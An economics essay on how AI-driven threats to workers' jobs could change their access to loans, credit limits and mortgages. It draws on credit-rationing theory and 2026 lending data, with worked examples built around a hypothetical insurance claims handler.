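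The second rule protects benefits from creditors. Under Section 207 of the Social Security Act (Social Security Administration, *Assignment*), recipients of federal retirement and disability benefits cannot sign over future payments to anyone, and ordinary creditors cannot seize them. The exceptions in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 79-4* are for federal taxes, child support and alimony. A borrower may repay a loan out of her benefits, but if she stops, the lender cannot take them.

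The two rules interact because a lender that must count a benefit as income may also consider whether it could seize that income after a default. Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of default and the lender pays 5% for its funds. If the lender could recover 40 cents of each dollar lent from her wages, its break-even interest rate would be about 12.2%. If her only income were a benefit it could not seize, the rate would be about 16.7%.

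It is less clear how automated lenders could make this adjustment. The rules let a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age, within limits, but do not give the same permission for public assistance. A loan officer may consider public assistance only when it bears on a specific question about creditworthiness. A lender whose software scores every fact at once might find it harder to stay within that limit.

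A new basic income would not have to follow the Social Security rule against pledging benefits. If people could pledge it, they would get cheaper loans, but they could also lose it. Someone who signed over $2,000 a month for thirty years at 12% interest would get about $194,000 today and have nothing to live on once that was spent.

Basic capital raises the same problem. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to transfer their holdings, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. Presumably some people would sell and others would buy. But a stake that nobody can transfer would be useless as collateral, although its dividends could still count as income.

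### Owners and people with only their labour

Suppose a neighbour of the claims handler receives the same $2,000 a month but owns a $300,000 house outright. She pays no rent, so after $1,100 in living costs and $300 set aside for property tax and repairs, she has $600 a month to spare. She could borrow $60,000 against the house at 8% over fifteen years and repay about $573 a month, while the claims handler could barely afford a $6,000 loan. If the neighbour defaulted, the lender could expect to recover its money by selling the house.

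An older homeowner could borrow without making monthly payments by taking out a reverse mortgage, which is typically open to people aged 62 and over. The lender pays her and normally waits for repayment until she dies, moves out permanently or transfers the house. The amount she can borrow depends on the value of the house, interest rates and her life expectancy, so the loan does not rely on future wages.

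Home values in an automated economy are uncertain. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that cheap houses would gain little from full automation, because they contribute nothing to making computers or robots and much of their value comes from the building itself or from being near other people. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, so many homeowners could own an asset that lenders accepted as collateral but that grew more slowly in value than the rest of the economy.

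Shares would probably do better as a source of income, though not necessarily as collateral. Trammell and Patel expect dividends to rise overall but note that share prices could fall. A shareholder would then have more income to repay a loan, while a lender that took the shares as collateral would lend less against them. But 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and about a quarter had no wealth or owed more than they owned. If people in that quarter lost their wages, they could offer a lender only a public payment or someone else's guarantee.

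Credit has also been a way for people without assets to acquire them. Suppose the claims handler has $50,000 saved and still earns her full salary. A $250,000 mortgage would let her buy a $300,000 home while she could afford the payments. If the lender refused her because it expected AI to take her job, she would lose that chance before losing any income, so the refusal would be more than a symptom of lost income.

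Yet buying with borrowed money would give her much less security than a public stake in capital. After five years at 7.2% interest, she would still owe about $236,000. If she then lost her job and had to sell at the price she had paid, she would have $64,000 left before selling costs. If the price had fallen by 11%, she would have $31,000, less than her original deposit.

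## When a lender refuses at any interest rate

A lender that fears the claims handler will lose her job may refuse her a loan instead of charging her more, because a higher interest rate doesn't always make up for the risk. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) explained why in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*. A higher rate changes who applies for loans and what they do with the money, and beyond some point these changes can cost the lender more than the extra interest brings in.

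In a simple example, 100 people each want to borrow $100 for a year and have no collateral. Fifty have a safe plan that will certainly turn the $100 into $120. The other fifty have a risky plan that has a 75% chance of paying $135 and otherwise pays nothing. The applicants know which plan they have, but the lender knows only that there are fifty of each. People borrow unless they expect to lose by it.

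| Interest rate | Who borrows | Lender's average return |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | everyone | −3.75% |
| 18.9% | everyone | 4% |
| 20% | everyone | 5% |
| 21% | only people with risky plans | −9.25% |
| 30% | only people with risky plans | −2.5% |
| 35% | only people with risky plans | 1.25% |

At interest rates up to 20%, everyone borrows and an average of 87.5% repay. At any higher rate, people with safe plans would owe more than their plans bring in, so they stop applying. People with risky plans keep borrowing at rates up to 35%, because they pay nothing if their plans fail. Even at 35%, the lender earns only 1.25% from them, so the most it can earn is 5%, by charging 20%.

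If the lender's required return is 4%, it can charge about 18.9% and lend to all 100 people. If its required return is 6%, it would have to charge all of them 21.1%, but half of them leave at 20%. No rate would earn the lender 6%, so nobody gets a loan, including fifty people who would certainly have repaid one. The lender would still refuse an applicant who offered to pay 30%, because only people with risky plans can gain from borrowing at that rate.

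### Why the lender's return has a peak

The result comes from the way a loan divides gains and losses. Stiglitz and Weiss write the two sides of the loan like this:

borrower's gain = max(R − (1 + r)B, −C)

lender's receipts = min(R + C, (1 + r)B)

R is what the borrower's plan pays, B is the amount borrowed, r is the interest rate and C is the collateral. The borrower keeps whatever the plan pays beyond the debt, so the lender never receives more than the debt. The borrower can lose no more than the collateral.

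Risk benefits borrowers at lenders' expense. With a $100 loan at 10% interest and no collateral, a plan that pays $120 for certain leaves the borrower $10 and the lender $110. A plan that is equally likely to pay $90 or $150 also pays $120 on average, but it leaves the borrower an average of $20 and the lender $100.

Raising the rate reduces every borrower's expected gain, and among plans with the same average payoff, the gain on the safest ones reaches zero first. The people who leave are the ones the lender most wants to keep. If failed plans pay nothing and there is no collateral, the lender's return is:

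q(r)(1 + r) − 1

Here q(r) is the average probability of repayment among people who still apply at rate r. A small increase in the rate changes this return by q + (1 + r)q′, where q′ is the change in q as the rate rises. The first term is the extra interest from people who repay, and the second is negative when safe borrowers leave. The return falls if q drops by a larger percentage than 1 + r rises. In the example, a tiny increase above 20% cuts q from 87.5% to 75%, a fall of about 14%.

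A higher rate can also change what a borrower does. Suppose someone borrowing $100 can choose between a plan that pays $120 for certain and one that has a 50% chance of paying $130 and otherwise pays nothing. At 10% interest, each plan gives her an expected gain of $10. At 15%, she expects $5 from the safe plan and $7.50 from the risky one, so she switches. The lender then loses an average of 42.5% instead of earning the 15% it would have earned on the safe plan.

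This second effect is probably weaker for household loans, because an employee has fewer chances than a business owner to gamble with borrowed money. It could still matter for someone choosing between a steady job and one paid on commission, if debt payments would take most of the steady wage.

### Three ways a lender might avoid refusing

The lender in the example can't give up on safe borrowers and charge the risky ones enough to cover their defaults, because the risky plan pays only $101.25 on average. Stiglitz and Weiss mostly assume that lenders have already sorted applicants by average payoff, so that the plans differ only in risk. If the risky plan paid $160 with a probability of 75%, its average payoff would also be $120. A lender that needs a 6% return could then charge about 41% and lend only to the risky borrowers. Stiglitz and Weiss allow for loans at two different rates in such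 cases.

Lenders will refuse everyone only if the risky borrowers have worse prospects on average or defaults are very expensive for the lender. Workers threatened by AI seem likely to have worse prospects. A claims handler whose job is in danger does not usually earn more than colleagues with safer jobs to make up for the risk.

Lenders could also ask for more collateral. Stiglitz and Weiss show that this too can leave lenders with riskier borrowers, because wealthy people can bear more risk and may be the only ones able to meet a high collateral requirement. This argument fits entrepreneurs better than employees. Savings help employees keep paying after a job loss, so requiring a bigger deposit would probably leave a mortgage lender with safer borrowers.

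A more promising approach is to offer several kinds of loan and let borrowers sort themselves. *Screening Using a Menu of Contracts in Imperfectly Competitive Markets* (Taburet, 2024) models lenders that offer a smaller loan at a low rate and a larger one at a high rate. People who are likely to default care less about the rate and choose the larger loan. Safe borrowers then pay a rate that reflects their own risk, but they have to accept smaller loans than they might otherwise have had. Taburet also found that riskier borrowers on LendingClub, an online lending platform, chose longer loans.

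A lender could try to identify which claims handlers expect to keep their jobs by offering them a low rate on a fifteen-year mortgage and a much higher one on a thirty-year mortgage. Those confident of keeping their jobs would be more willing to take the shorter loan. This works only if applicants know more about their job prospects than the lender does.

### Groups that no lender serves

So far, all the applicants have looked alike to the lender. Stiglitz and Weiss also consider a lender that can tell groups of applicants apart, but not the people within each group. Each group then has its own peak, which is the highest return the lender can earn from it at any interest rate.

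Suppose the highest return lenders can expect at any interest rate is 12% from nurses, 8% from electricians and 5% from claims handlers, and their cost of funds is 6%. Lenders compete for the nurses and electricians until they earn 6% on each group. They lend nothing to claims handlers. Stiglitz and Weiss write that such groups "may be termed" redlined, since there is "no interest rate at which they would get loans". They apply the word to any group whose highest expected return is below the cost of funds, so it covers cases without prejudice or a neighbourhood map.

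Their definition of credit rationing also includes identifiable groups "unable to obtain loans at any interest rate". This is close to exclusion, but the definition covers only groups that would get loans if more credit were available. Claims handlers in the example meet that condition, because they could borrow again if the required return fell to 4%. Competition for funds from AI companies could raise the required return and shut out groups whose own prospects had not changed.

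The people lenders refuse are not necessarily those who would gain the least from a loan. A lender cares about what it can collect, while the total benefit of a loan includes what the borrower keeps. Stiglitz and Weiss therefore see no reason to assume that credit goes to the people who would use it best. Retraining might benefit a claims handler more than a new van would benefit an electrician, yet only the electrician could get a loan.

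Interest rates may reveal little about how many applicants lenders refuse. In one model, lenders who already turn away some applicants at the most profitable rate use extra funds to make more loans at the same rate. If they lost funds, they would refuse more applicants without changing the published rate.

### How a small change can close a market

Mankiw (1986), in *The Allocation of Credit and Financial Collapse*, applied similar reasoning to student loans. In his model, students differ in how much they gain from education and how likely they are to repay, and lenders can observe neither. A student borrows if the education is worth more than she expects to repay. Lenders set a single rate that earns their required return on the average student who borrows.

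In one of Mankiw's examples, each dollar spent on education brings every student a later benefit of $2.20, and students' probabilities of repayment are spread evenly from zero to one. If everyone borrows, half the students repay on average. Once the interest charged over the whole loan exceeds 120%, the students most likely to repay start to stop borrowing. Further increases in the rate then lower the average probability of repayment just enough to cancel the extra interest, so a lender never collects more than $1.10 on average per dollar lent.

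If lenders require a return of 9% over the life of the loan, every student can borrow, but if they require 11%, none can, even though the education is still worth about twice what it costs. Mankiw calls this a "collapsed" credit market. The market can also collapse for all borrowers if some of them become slightly riskier.

Another of his results is closely relevant to AI. When students' probabilities of repayment are spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, the share of students who borrow depends on the ratio between those values, not on the level of risk. The next table assumes that education is worth $1.25 per dollar spent and that the required return is 5%.

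| Range of repayment probabilities | Share who borrow | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 100% | 47% | 70% |
| 40% to 80% | 47% | about 113% |
| 25% to 100% | 16% | 240% |

The students who borrow are always the ones least likely to repay. If lenders could see each student's probability of repaying, every student in the table could borrow, because the education is worth more than the money costs.

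AI could greatly widen the range of risk within a single occupation. Lenders could adjust if it raised every claims handler's risk by a similar proportion. But if it made some handlers more valuable and others unnecessary, and lenders could not tell which were which, the safest handlers might be the first to give up on borrowing.

Mankiw's model is less suited to the most pessimistic forecasts, because it treats the probability of repaying as separate from the value of the education. If a graduate defaults because AI now does the work she trained for, her education is also worth less. Mankiw shows that a government guarantee can reopen a market that closed only because lenders lacked information, even if the government knows no more than they do. But if the wages graduates trained for had disappeared, a guarantee would fund courses that were no longer worth taking.

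### When hidden information lets too many people borrow

De Meza and Webb (1987) conclude in *Too much investment* that lenders who cannot see everything about borrowers can finance more investment than is efficient, rather than less. They argue that an interest rate above the free-market level would correct this.

The difference comes from how borrowers vary. In Stiglitz and Weiss's main model, a plan that is more likely to fail also pays more when it succeeds. In de Meza and Webb's, borrowers differ in their probability of success. Suppose every plan needs a $100 loan and pays $135 if it works. Half the plans have a 95% probability of success and half have 75%. A lender that needs a 4% return and cannot tell the plans apart charges everyone about 22.4%. The weaker plans bring in an average of $101.25, less than the $104 that each loan must return, so lending to them wastes money. Their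 owners still borrow because the stronger borrowers' interest covers the weaker borrowers' defaults.

A higher rate would improve the pool of applicants if each borrower had to give up $5 of other income to carry out a plan. People with weak plans would stop applying at about 28% and people with strong plans at about 30%, so a tax that raised the rate to 29% would remove only the weak plans.

The pattern among workers depends on what they borrow for. Dental treatment is worth as much to someone about to lose her job as to anyone else. If she expects to default, she expects to repay less, so she will accept a rate that a safer colleague would refuse, much as in Mankiw's market. A course in handling disputed claims pays off only if that work continues, so a worker with poor prospects gains less from it and may be the first to drop out of the market, much as in de Meza and Webb's model.

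In the first case, better prediction can restore loans to reliable people whom a closed market had shut out. In the second, it mostly stops loans to people who were unlikely to repay, and lowers the price for everyone else.

### Payoffs as future wages

For most people, the payoff that matters to a lender is the part of their wages they can spare. Suppose the claims handler needs $10,000 for a course that will add $12,000 to her pay over the following year. She is the safe borrower from the first example, with every figure multiplied by 100. A lender that knew she was safe and required a 6% return could charge her 6%, and she would be $1,400 better off.

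Now suppose AI lowers the pay for the work she is training for, so that the course adds only $10,400 to her income. The lender needs $10,600 back. Even if it can predict her income perfectly, no interest rate makes the loan worthwhile, because she would have to repay more than the course earns her. Better information helps a lender tell borrowers apart, but it does not raise the return on the course.

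The general limit on a one-year loan without collateral is:

L ≤ E[W]/(1 + ρ)

L is the size of the loan, E[W] is the average amount the borrower will have for repayment, and ρ is the required return. If ρ is 6%, an E[W] of $12,000 supports a loan of up to about $11,300, and an E[W] of $10,400 supports one of up to about $9,800. Other wages or savings would add to E[W].

The formula also shows why people whose wages fall may still be able to borrow. Stiglitz and Weiss assume that a plan has a fixed cost and that a smaller loan is useless. That is roughly true of a course or the cheapest flat in a town, but many households could still use a smaller loan. If the claims handler's pay fell from $6,000 to $3,500 a month and she had no other debts, monthly payments of $1,225 would still support a thirty-year mortgage of about $180,000 at 7.2%. She would be shut out only if no home at that price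 existed, or if the lender doubted that even the lower wage would last.

### Selling a share of future pay

An entrepreneur who cannot get a loan may be able to sell shares in the business. According to *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (Stiglitz, 1995), later work showed that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs raise equity, although other assumptions can produce rationing in equity markets too.

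Workers could do something similar by selling a percentage of their future earnings. This looks well suited to an uncertain labour market, because a worker's payments would rise and fall with her income, and she would owe little if she lost her job. An investor who thinks AI will make some graduates very rich and others unemployed could buy a share of each one's earnings.

Herbst and Hendren (2024), in *Opportunity Unraveled*, investigated why such finance is so rare for American college students. They found that students know a good deal more about their future earnings, their employment and whether they will finish college than an investor could work out from their observable characteristics. Students who expect to earn little are the most eager to sell a share. To cover that risk, an investor would have to charge the typical student $1.64 in today's money for every dollar of finance. They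 estimate that students are not willing to pay that much, so the market never forms.

A small example shows how this market shrinks. Three students who look alike to an investor expect to earn $1 million, $1.5 million and $2 million over their lives, and each will give up at most 10% more than she receives. The investor offers each student $15,000 for 1% of her earnings, which is the average value of the three shares. The third student refuses because her share is worth $20,000. The other two shares are worth $12,500 on average, but at that price the second student also refuses, because hers is worth $15,000. The investor can then offer only $10,000, the value of the first student's share.

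Better prediction might help this market more than it helps ordinary loans, because an investor who could price each student's share separately would not need to worry about who accepts. But the predictions would have to capture what students know about themselves, such as how hard they mean to work. Better prediction also could not insure a student whose earnings the investor already expected to be low, because the investor would pay little for her share.

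### Workers who foresee their own job loss

Private insurance against unemployment would make workers safer borrowers, but hardly anyone sells it. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, tested whether hardly anyone sells it because workers see job losses coming. He used a long-running American survey that asked employed people, mostly aged 50 to 64, to estimate their percentage chance of losing their job in the next twelve months. The data covered about 3,500 households between 1992 and 2013.

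People overestimated their chance of losing their jobs, giving a mean probability of 15.7% when only 3.1% of them did. Their answers still helped predict job loss. An answer ten percentage points higher went with a 0.8-point higher rate of job loss, even among people with the same industry, occupation, wage, time in the job and other characteristics.

People also acted on what they knew about their risk of losing their job. Spouses of those who put the risk above 50% were two percentage points more likely to start work than spouses of those who put it at zero. On average, 3.9% of spouses started work. In another survey, households spent 2.7% less on food in the one to two years before the main earner became unemployed, while that person still had a job.

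An insurer would attract the workers who expected to need the insurance. Hendren calculates that an insurer could profit only if workers accepted a price at least 70% above the expected payouts, and his central estimates of this markup exceed 300%. Most of his estimates of the markup workers would accept are between 16% and about 60%. One company, PayCheck Guardian, began selling such policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009.

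Workers' knowledge that they may lose their jobs could also harm lenders, since it gives them a good reason to borrow first. Hendren did not study this, though he cites earlier work that found adverse selection in insurance that pays people's mortgages after a job loss. An automated lender might infer some of what workers know from cash-flow data, where a falling food bill or a spouse's first payslip would appear long before a missed payment. The average fall in food spending, 2.7%, is too small to reveal much about one household, but a model could combine it with many other signs.

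Workers also have little advance knowledge of job losses. Hendren estimates that they get about 80% of the information about a job loss in the year before it happens, and another 10% in the year before that. Most would have little private knowledge about their job prospects in the later years of a mortgage. A lender with a good model of how AI will affect each occupation might know more about those years than its customers do, which would reverse the assumption behind all these theories.

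### When the lender finds out first

If lenders could foresee job losses accurately, some borrowers would lose a form of protection. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can leave people worse off if it arrives before they have insured themselves. If everyone knows which houses will burn down tomorrow, the owners of those houses can't get insurance, and the other owners no longer want it.

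Suppose ten claims handlers each earn $60,000, and one of them will drop to $20,000, but nobody knows which. If each pays $4,000 into a fund and the unlucky one receives the $40,000, all ten will have $56,000. If they instead learn from a perfect forecast who it will be before they set up the fund, the other nine have no reason to contribute, so they keep $60,000 and she has $20,000. Total income is the same, but before the forecast all ten would have preferred the fund. If each extra dollar matters less as income rises, following the logarithm economists often assume, facing the risk uninsured was as bad for each of them as losing about $2,200 of the $56,000 for certain.

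Ordinary lending contains some of this insurance. Suppose each of the ten borrows $10,000 from a lender that pays 5% for its funds, and the unlucky one will repay nothing. If the lender cannot identify her in advance, it charges everyone 16.7% to break even. The nine who keep their jobs repay about $11,667 each, which covers her default. If the lender can identify her, it refuses her and charges the other nine 5%. The nine together save $10,500, which is what her loan would have cost the lender.

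Default is a poor kind of insurance, because it damages the borrower's credit record and she may lose property. An unused credit limit protects her better, but a card issuer that predicts she will lose her job can cut the limit before she needs it.

A borrower's protection depends on whether the lender made a binding promise before it learned the bad news. A claims handler who signed a thirty-year fixed-rate mortgage in 2026 would keep its terms even if the lender decided in 2030 that the job had no future. A claims handler applying for new credit in 2030 would not have that protection.

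Hirshleifer's argument is strongest when nobody can usefully act on the information. A warning could help the claims handler if it came early enough for her to retrain or to avoid buying a flat she would later have to sell, and Hendren's evidence suggests that families respond to such warnings. But the lender would have to tell her what it expected, because a refusal alone would deny her the loan without giving her anything to act on.

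### What better prediction would change

The effect of prediction on access to credit depends on both the borrower and the required return. The next table shows the first example alongside a version in which the safe plan pays only $104 for all fifty people who have one.

| Borrower | Required return | Lender cannot tell borrowers apart | Lender predicts perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan, pays $120 | 4% | borrows at about 18.9% | borrows at 4% |
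| Risky plan | 4% | borrows at about 18.9% | refused |
| Safe plan, pays $120 | 6% | refused | borrows at 6% |
| Risky plan | 6% | refused | refused |
| Safe plan, pays only $104 | 4% | refused | borrows at 4%, with nothing left over |
| Safe plan, pays only $104 | 6% | refused | refused |

Automation can end exclusion that occurs because lenders cannot tell reliable borrowers from unreliable ones, but it cannot help people whose expected income is too low to repay a useful loan at the return the lender requires.

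It would also exclude some borrowers. At a required return of 4%, people with risky plans can borrow as long as the lender can't tell them apart from everyone else. Once the lender can identify them, it would have to charge them 38.7% to break even, which is more than their plans can ever pay. The loans they lose were wasteful in one sense, because each plan returned $2.75 less on average than the lender required. But each of these borrowers had expected to gain about $12, and in a labour market disrupted by AI many of them would also be losing their wages.

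Imperfect prediction could shut out safe borrowers too. Hachem (2020), in *Inefficiently Low Screening with Walrasian Markets*, argues that informed lenders keep the good borrowers they find, leaving a worse pool for other lenders. She concludes that these informed lenders are too selective, although the market as a whole does too little screening. In the model of lenders buying precision, people in the worse pool could still borrow at a high rate. But if lenders' returns peak at some interest rate and fall above it, those people may not be able to borrow at all.

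In the first example, losing just seven safe borrowers is enough to stop lending to the rest of the pool. Lenders that cannot tell applicants apart require a return of 4%, which they can earn only if at least 47% of the pool has safe plans. Suppose a new lender's software recognises seven of the fifty safe borrowers and offers them cheaper loans. The safe share of the remaining pool falls to 46%, and the most the other lenders can earn drops to just under 3.9%, so they stop lending. The other 43 safe borrowers lose their loans because the software did not recognise them.

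## Whether lenders act on falling income prospects

Lenders could shut out the claims handler early only if they acted on a forecast of her income. As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that any lender had refused someone a loan because AI threatened their work. In the 2000s, American lenders barely cut people's credit limits even after they lost their jobs. But European banks have changed their estimates of firms' default risk as attention to AI has grown, and American regulators have told lenders to consider whether one group of workers can keep earning.

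### Credit limits after a layoff

A job loss is an easier test than a forecast, because the income has already gone. For *Can the Unemployed Borrow?* (2018), Braxton, Herkenhoff and Phillips linked American credit reports from 2001 to 2008 with earnings records from 11 states. They followed 31,000 people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2003 and 2007, and compared them with 30,000 people who kept theirs at firms that also had mass layoffs. Everyone in both groups had worked for their firm for at least three years. The credit limits in the table are for revolving credit, such as cards and home equity lines, which people can draw on without a new application.

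| Compared with people who kept their jobs | Year of the layoff | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Annual earnings | nearly $3,000 lower | nearly $14,000 lower |
| Total credit limit | $925 lower | just under $1,700 lower |
| Chance of a payment 30 days late | 1.2 points higher | about 3 points higher |
| Chance that a lender wrote off a debt | nearly 0.9 points higher | nearly 3 points higher |

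Before they were laid off, the workers earned about $44,000 a year and had an average credit limit of just over $27,000. A year after the layoff, the gap in earnings was almost a third of their old pay, but the gap in credit limits was only about 6% of their old limits. Their credit scores also fell too little to make new borrowing much more expensive.

Before they lost their jobs, the workers had enough unused credit to replace 43% of a year's income, on average, but many had far less. In slides for a later version of the study, Braxton, Herkenhoff and Phillips (2022) used records up to 2014 and found an average of 39% but a median of only about 8%, or about one month's pay.

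About a third of the workers in the 2018 draft borrowed more after losing their jobs, a third defaulted or paid down debt, and the rest kept roughly the same debt. The fifth with the highest credit scores borrowed enough to replace more than 20% of their lost earnings, while the two fifths with the lowest scores reduced their balances. The 2022 figures, which group people by unused credit instead, are smaller. For each dollar of lost earnings, people with the most unused credit borrowed about 5 cents and people with the least cut their debt by about 10 cents.

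Four years after the layoff, people who had lost their jobs were still almost two percentage points more likely to have a debt with a collection agency. So lenders did eventually penalise many of these workers, but for missing payments rather than because of a forecast that their income would fall.

Many of the workers could expect their income to recover. Nearly a third immediately found a job that paid more than their old one. Braxton and colleagues found that workers with lasting losses and workers with temporary ones borrowed and defaulted similarly, perhaps because nobody could tell at the time which losses would last. If everyone believed that AI had ended claims handling as an occupation, laid-off claims handlers might borrow less and lenders might cut their credit limits more.

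### Why a fixed limit works as insurance

A lender sets a credit line's limit and interest rate in advance, and neither depends on what the borrower later earns. Suppose the claims handler has a card with $9,000 of unused credit at 20% interest, which she got when the bank put her default probability at 5%. She then loses her job, and her default probability rises to 40%. A lender that recovered nothing after a default would have to charge 75% on a new loan to break even, or $6,750 a year on $9,000, while she would still pay $1,800 a year to borrow that amount on her card.

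In the published version of the study, Braxton, Herkenhoff and Phillips (2024) modelled fixed credit lines and compared them with a hypothetical market in which lenders reprice debt every period. The fixed lines did more to protect people's spending when they lost their jobs. Because American workers have so much of this credit, the government in the model could pay unemployed people somewhat less than it does now, but not if lenders repriced debt every period.

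The 2022 version measures the value of credit by comparing the best level of public support with and without it. In the model, that level replaced 34.8% of lost income when 78% of people had access to credit, as they did in the 2000s, and 41.4% when nobody did. The actual American figure was 41.2%. Public support also helped to keep credit available, because cutting it too far made more people default and lenders withdrew.

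But American card issuers can usually lower an unused credit limit without the customer's consent. Hirshleifer's argument therefore implies that the card protects the claims handler only while the issuer does not know that her job is in danger, or does not act on it.

### Watching a borrower's bank account

Some lenders already look at customers' bank accounts when deciding whether to lend. Affirm, an American company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in January 2026 that it was using account balances and cash-flow trends to assess some customers. According to PYMNTS's *Affirm Adds Account Balances and Cash Flow Trends to Underwriting*, these customers had an Affirm card and had either linked an outside bank account or opened an account with Affirm. The company planned to extend this to more customers who linked their accounts.

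Affirm makes lending decisions at the checkout, so a customer's latest bank data can affect her next purchase. This is much closer to a market in which lenders keep repricing debt than to a fixed credit line. Affirm says the data help it lend to people with little credit history and to people who have just found a job or had a raise, but the same data would also show that someone's pay had stopped.

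Customers can choose whether to link an outside account, but that choice may protect them less than it seems to. Suppose 100 customers look alike to a lender and 80 of them have steady pay. If 60 of those 80 link their accounts to prove it, only half of the remaining 40 have steady pay. The lender then has good reason to treat anyone without a linked account as a worse risk, including the 20 who have steady pay but value their privacy.

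Whether lenders use bank data to cut limits on existing cards is much less clear. A bank that held both a customer's card and her current account could already have seen her pay stop in 2005, so lack of data cannot fully explain why limits fell so little. Banks may have expected most of these customers to find work, or may not have wanted to lose them. Monitoring would do the most harm if lenders had better data and stopped expecting incomes to recover.

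### What mortgage lenders look at now

New mortgages depend much more on whether the applicant has a job. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), an American research and policy organisation, Fannie Mae and its counterpart Freddie Mac require two years of stable employment history. From 2018 to 2024, four automated systems assessed about 87% of new American mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each developed one, and federal agencies developed the other two. The models in these systems use data on how past loans performed, and very few of the people who took out those loans could have lost their jobs to AI.

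In recent decades, mortgage lenders have become stricter about applicants' credit records but have let them commit more of their future income to debt payments. Between 1998 and 2024, the average credit score of people taking out a mortgage to buy a home rose from 693 to 742, and their average debt-to-income ratio rose by 7.5 percentage points. The claims handler has a good credit score because she has never missed a payment, but her debt-to-income ratio matters more if her income falls.

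Refusals therefore fall mostly on people with weak credit records. Between 2013 and 2025, lenders refused about 14% of all mortgage applicants in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They refused 65% of applicants with credit scores below 620, 38% of those with scores from 620 to 679, and 20% of those from 680 to 719. Loans to home buyers with scores from 601 to 660 fell from 1.08 million in 2000 to 293,000 in 2024. The Pew Charitable Trusts argue that many of the people now shut out could repay a mortgage.

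These standards have made mortgages safer in a repeat of the 2007–2009 recession. Researchers at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, estimated that 18.4% of mortgages made in 1997 would default in such a recession, compared with 13.5% of those made in 2019. But a crisis that started with job losses among office workers might hit people with high credit scores much harder than that recession did.

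Default rates are also low because lenders help borrowers in trouble. *Mortgage lending standards are so tight* (Ma, 2026) reports that only 4% to 5% of borrowers who fall behind now default, down from 55% in the early 2000s. Lenders let many of them defer payments or change the terms of the loan, though this would help less if a borrower's income never recovered.

### Refusal rates in 2026

Credit refusals fell in 2026, but they should have risen if lenders had begun to refuse large numbers of people because of AI. The New York Fed regularly asks people whether a lender has rejected them for any kind of credit in the past twelve months. PYMNTS's *Fed Data Finds Consumers Want More Credit but Not More Cards* reports a rejection rate of 24.8% in October 2025, the highest the survey had recorded. By February 2026 it was 15.9%, the lowest since June 2021, according to PYMNTS's *Credit Applications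 Hit 3-Year Peak as Banks Slash Rejection Rates* (2026). In June it was 16.1%, compared with 23.1% a year earlier, according to the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026).

The fall between October and February is surprisingly large. The two surveys asked about periods that overlapped by eight months, so part of the difference may come from who happened to answer. Still, the low June figure makes a sudden rise in refusals unlikely.

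People were also applying for more credit. Cyprus Mail's *US credit applications hit four year high as families seek higher limits* (2026) reports that most of the extra interest in February was in higher card limits, not new loans. Some applicants may have wanted a reserve in case they lost their jobs, though the survey results do not show why they applied.

In a Federal Reserve survey, banks reported tighter lending standards in the third quarter for small businesses and subprime mortgages, among others, according to PYMNTS's *Fed* (2026). This looks like ordinary caution, since subprime borrowers have weak credit records. A lender worried about AI would have more reason to reconsider lending to office workers with excellent records, like the prime borrowers in CitriniResearch's scenario.

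### The safest borrowers may be the most exposed

Hurlin and Pérignon (2026), in *The Safe-Tail Paradox*, argue that the people credit models rate as safest are the most exposed to AI. The models give better scores to people with high incomes and stable employment, which are more common in office work that AI can do. If AI replaced those workers or cut their pay, the risk would be concentrated among the borrowers banks worry about least.

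Hurlin and Pérignon designed a stress test that estimates, borrower by borrower, how loans would perform under bad conditions. They applied it to a portfolio of invented borrowers whose characteristics matched the French mortgage market. They then increased the adoption of AI in the test and calculated how much capital a bank would need, meaning money from its owners that can absorb losses on loans. The capital requirement rose six times as much for the safest class of borrowers as for the riskiest.

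Part of such a gap would appear even if AI raised everyone's default probability by the same amount, because under international capital rules a small rise in that probability adds most to a bank's required capital when the borrower is very safe. The next table applies the standard formula to a $100,000 mortgage and assumes the bank would lose 20% of the loan after a default.

| Borrower | Default probability | Capital the bank needs | Increase |
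|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | rises from 0.2% to 0.7% | rises from about $640 to $1,580 | about $930 |
| Risky | rises from 5% to 5.5% | rises from about $5,270 to $5,530 | about $260 |

The same rise of half a percentage point adds more than three times as much capital for the safe borrower, but she is still much less likely to default. If capital cost the bank ten percentage points a year more than deposits, the extra $930 would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate. A bank that accepted these figures would have a reason to charge the safe borrower slightly more, but hardly any reason to refuse her.

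A simulation like this can show where losses would fall if AI reduced incomes as the researchers assume, but not how many exposed workers would really lose income or how banks would respond. People with high credit scores also tend to have more savings, so they could keep making loan payments for longer after losing a job.

In an article in The Banker, Hurlin and Pérignon want banks to start including occupations' AI exposure in their stress tests, according to HEC Paris' summary, *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests*. This would better prepare banks for losses and give them a measure they could use to decide whom to lend to.

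### Why banks think AI makes firms safer

Banks have already reacted to AI in their lending to businesses. *Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, studies loans to unlisted firms in Germany, France, Italy and Spain from 2021 to 2024. It uses about 6.8 million quarterly records, in which banks report their own estimates of the probability that each borrower will default within a year. The paper compares industries with different levels of exposure to AI, and measures public attention to AI by Google searches and Wikipedia page visits.

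When attention to AI rose by one standard deviation, banks' estimates of default risk fell by about 5% for firms in the most exposed quarter of industries, relative to other firms. A 2% default probability would fall to about 1.9%. The change is small, but banks use these estimates to set interest rates and credit limits. It also happened within existing lending relationships, so firms moving to more lenient banks cannot explain it.

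Firms can gain from AI even if their workers lose. Suppose an insurer earns $100 in revenue, pays $60 in wages and $30 in other costs, and owes its bank $8. It has $2 left, so a 3% fall in revenue would leave it unable to pay everyone. If it spends $3 on AI that lets it cut wages to $50, it has $9 left and could survive a fall of up to 9%. The bank's loan to the insurer becomes safer, but its mortgages to the insurer's former staff become riskier.

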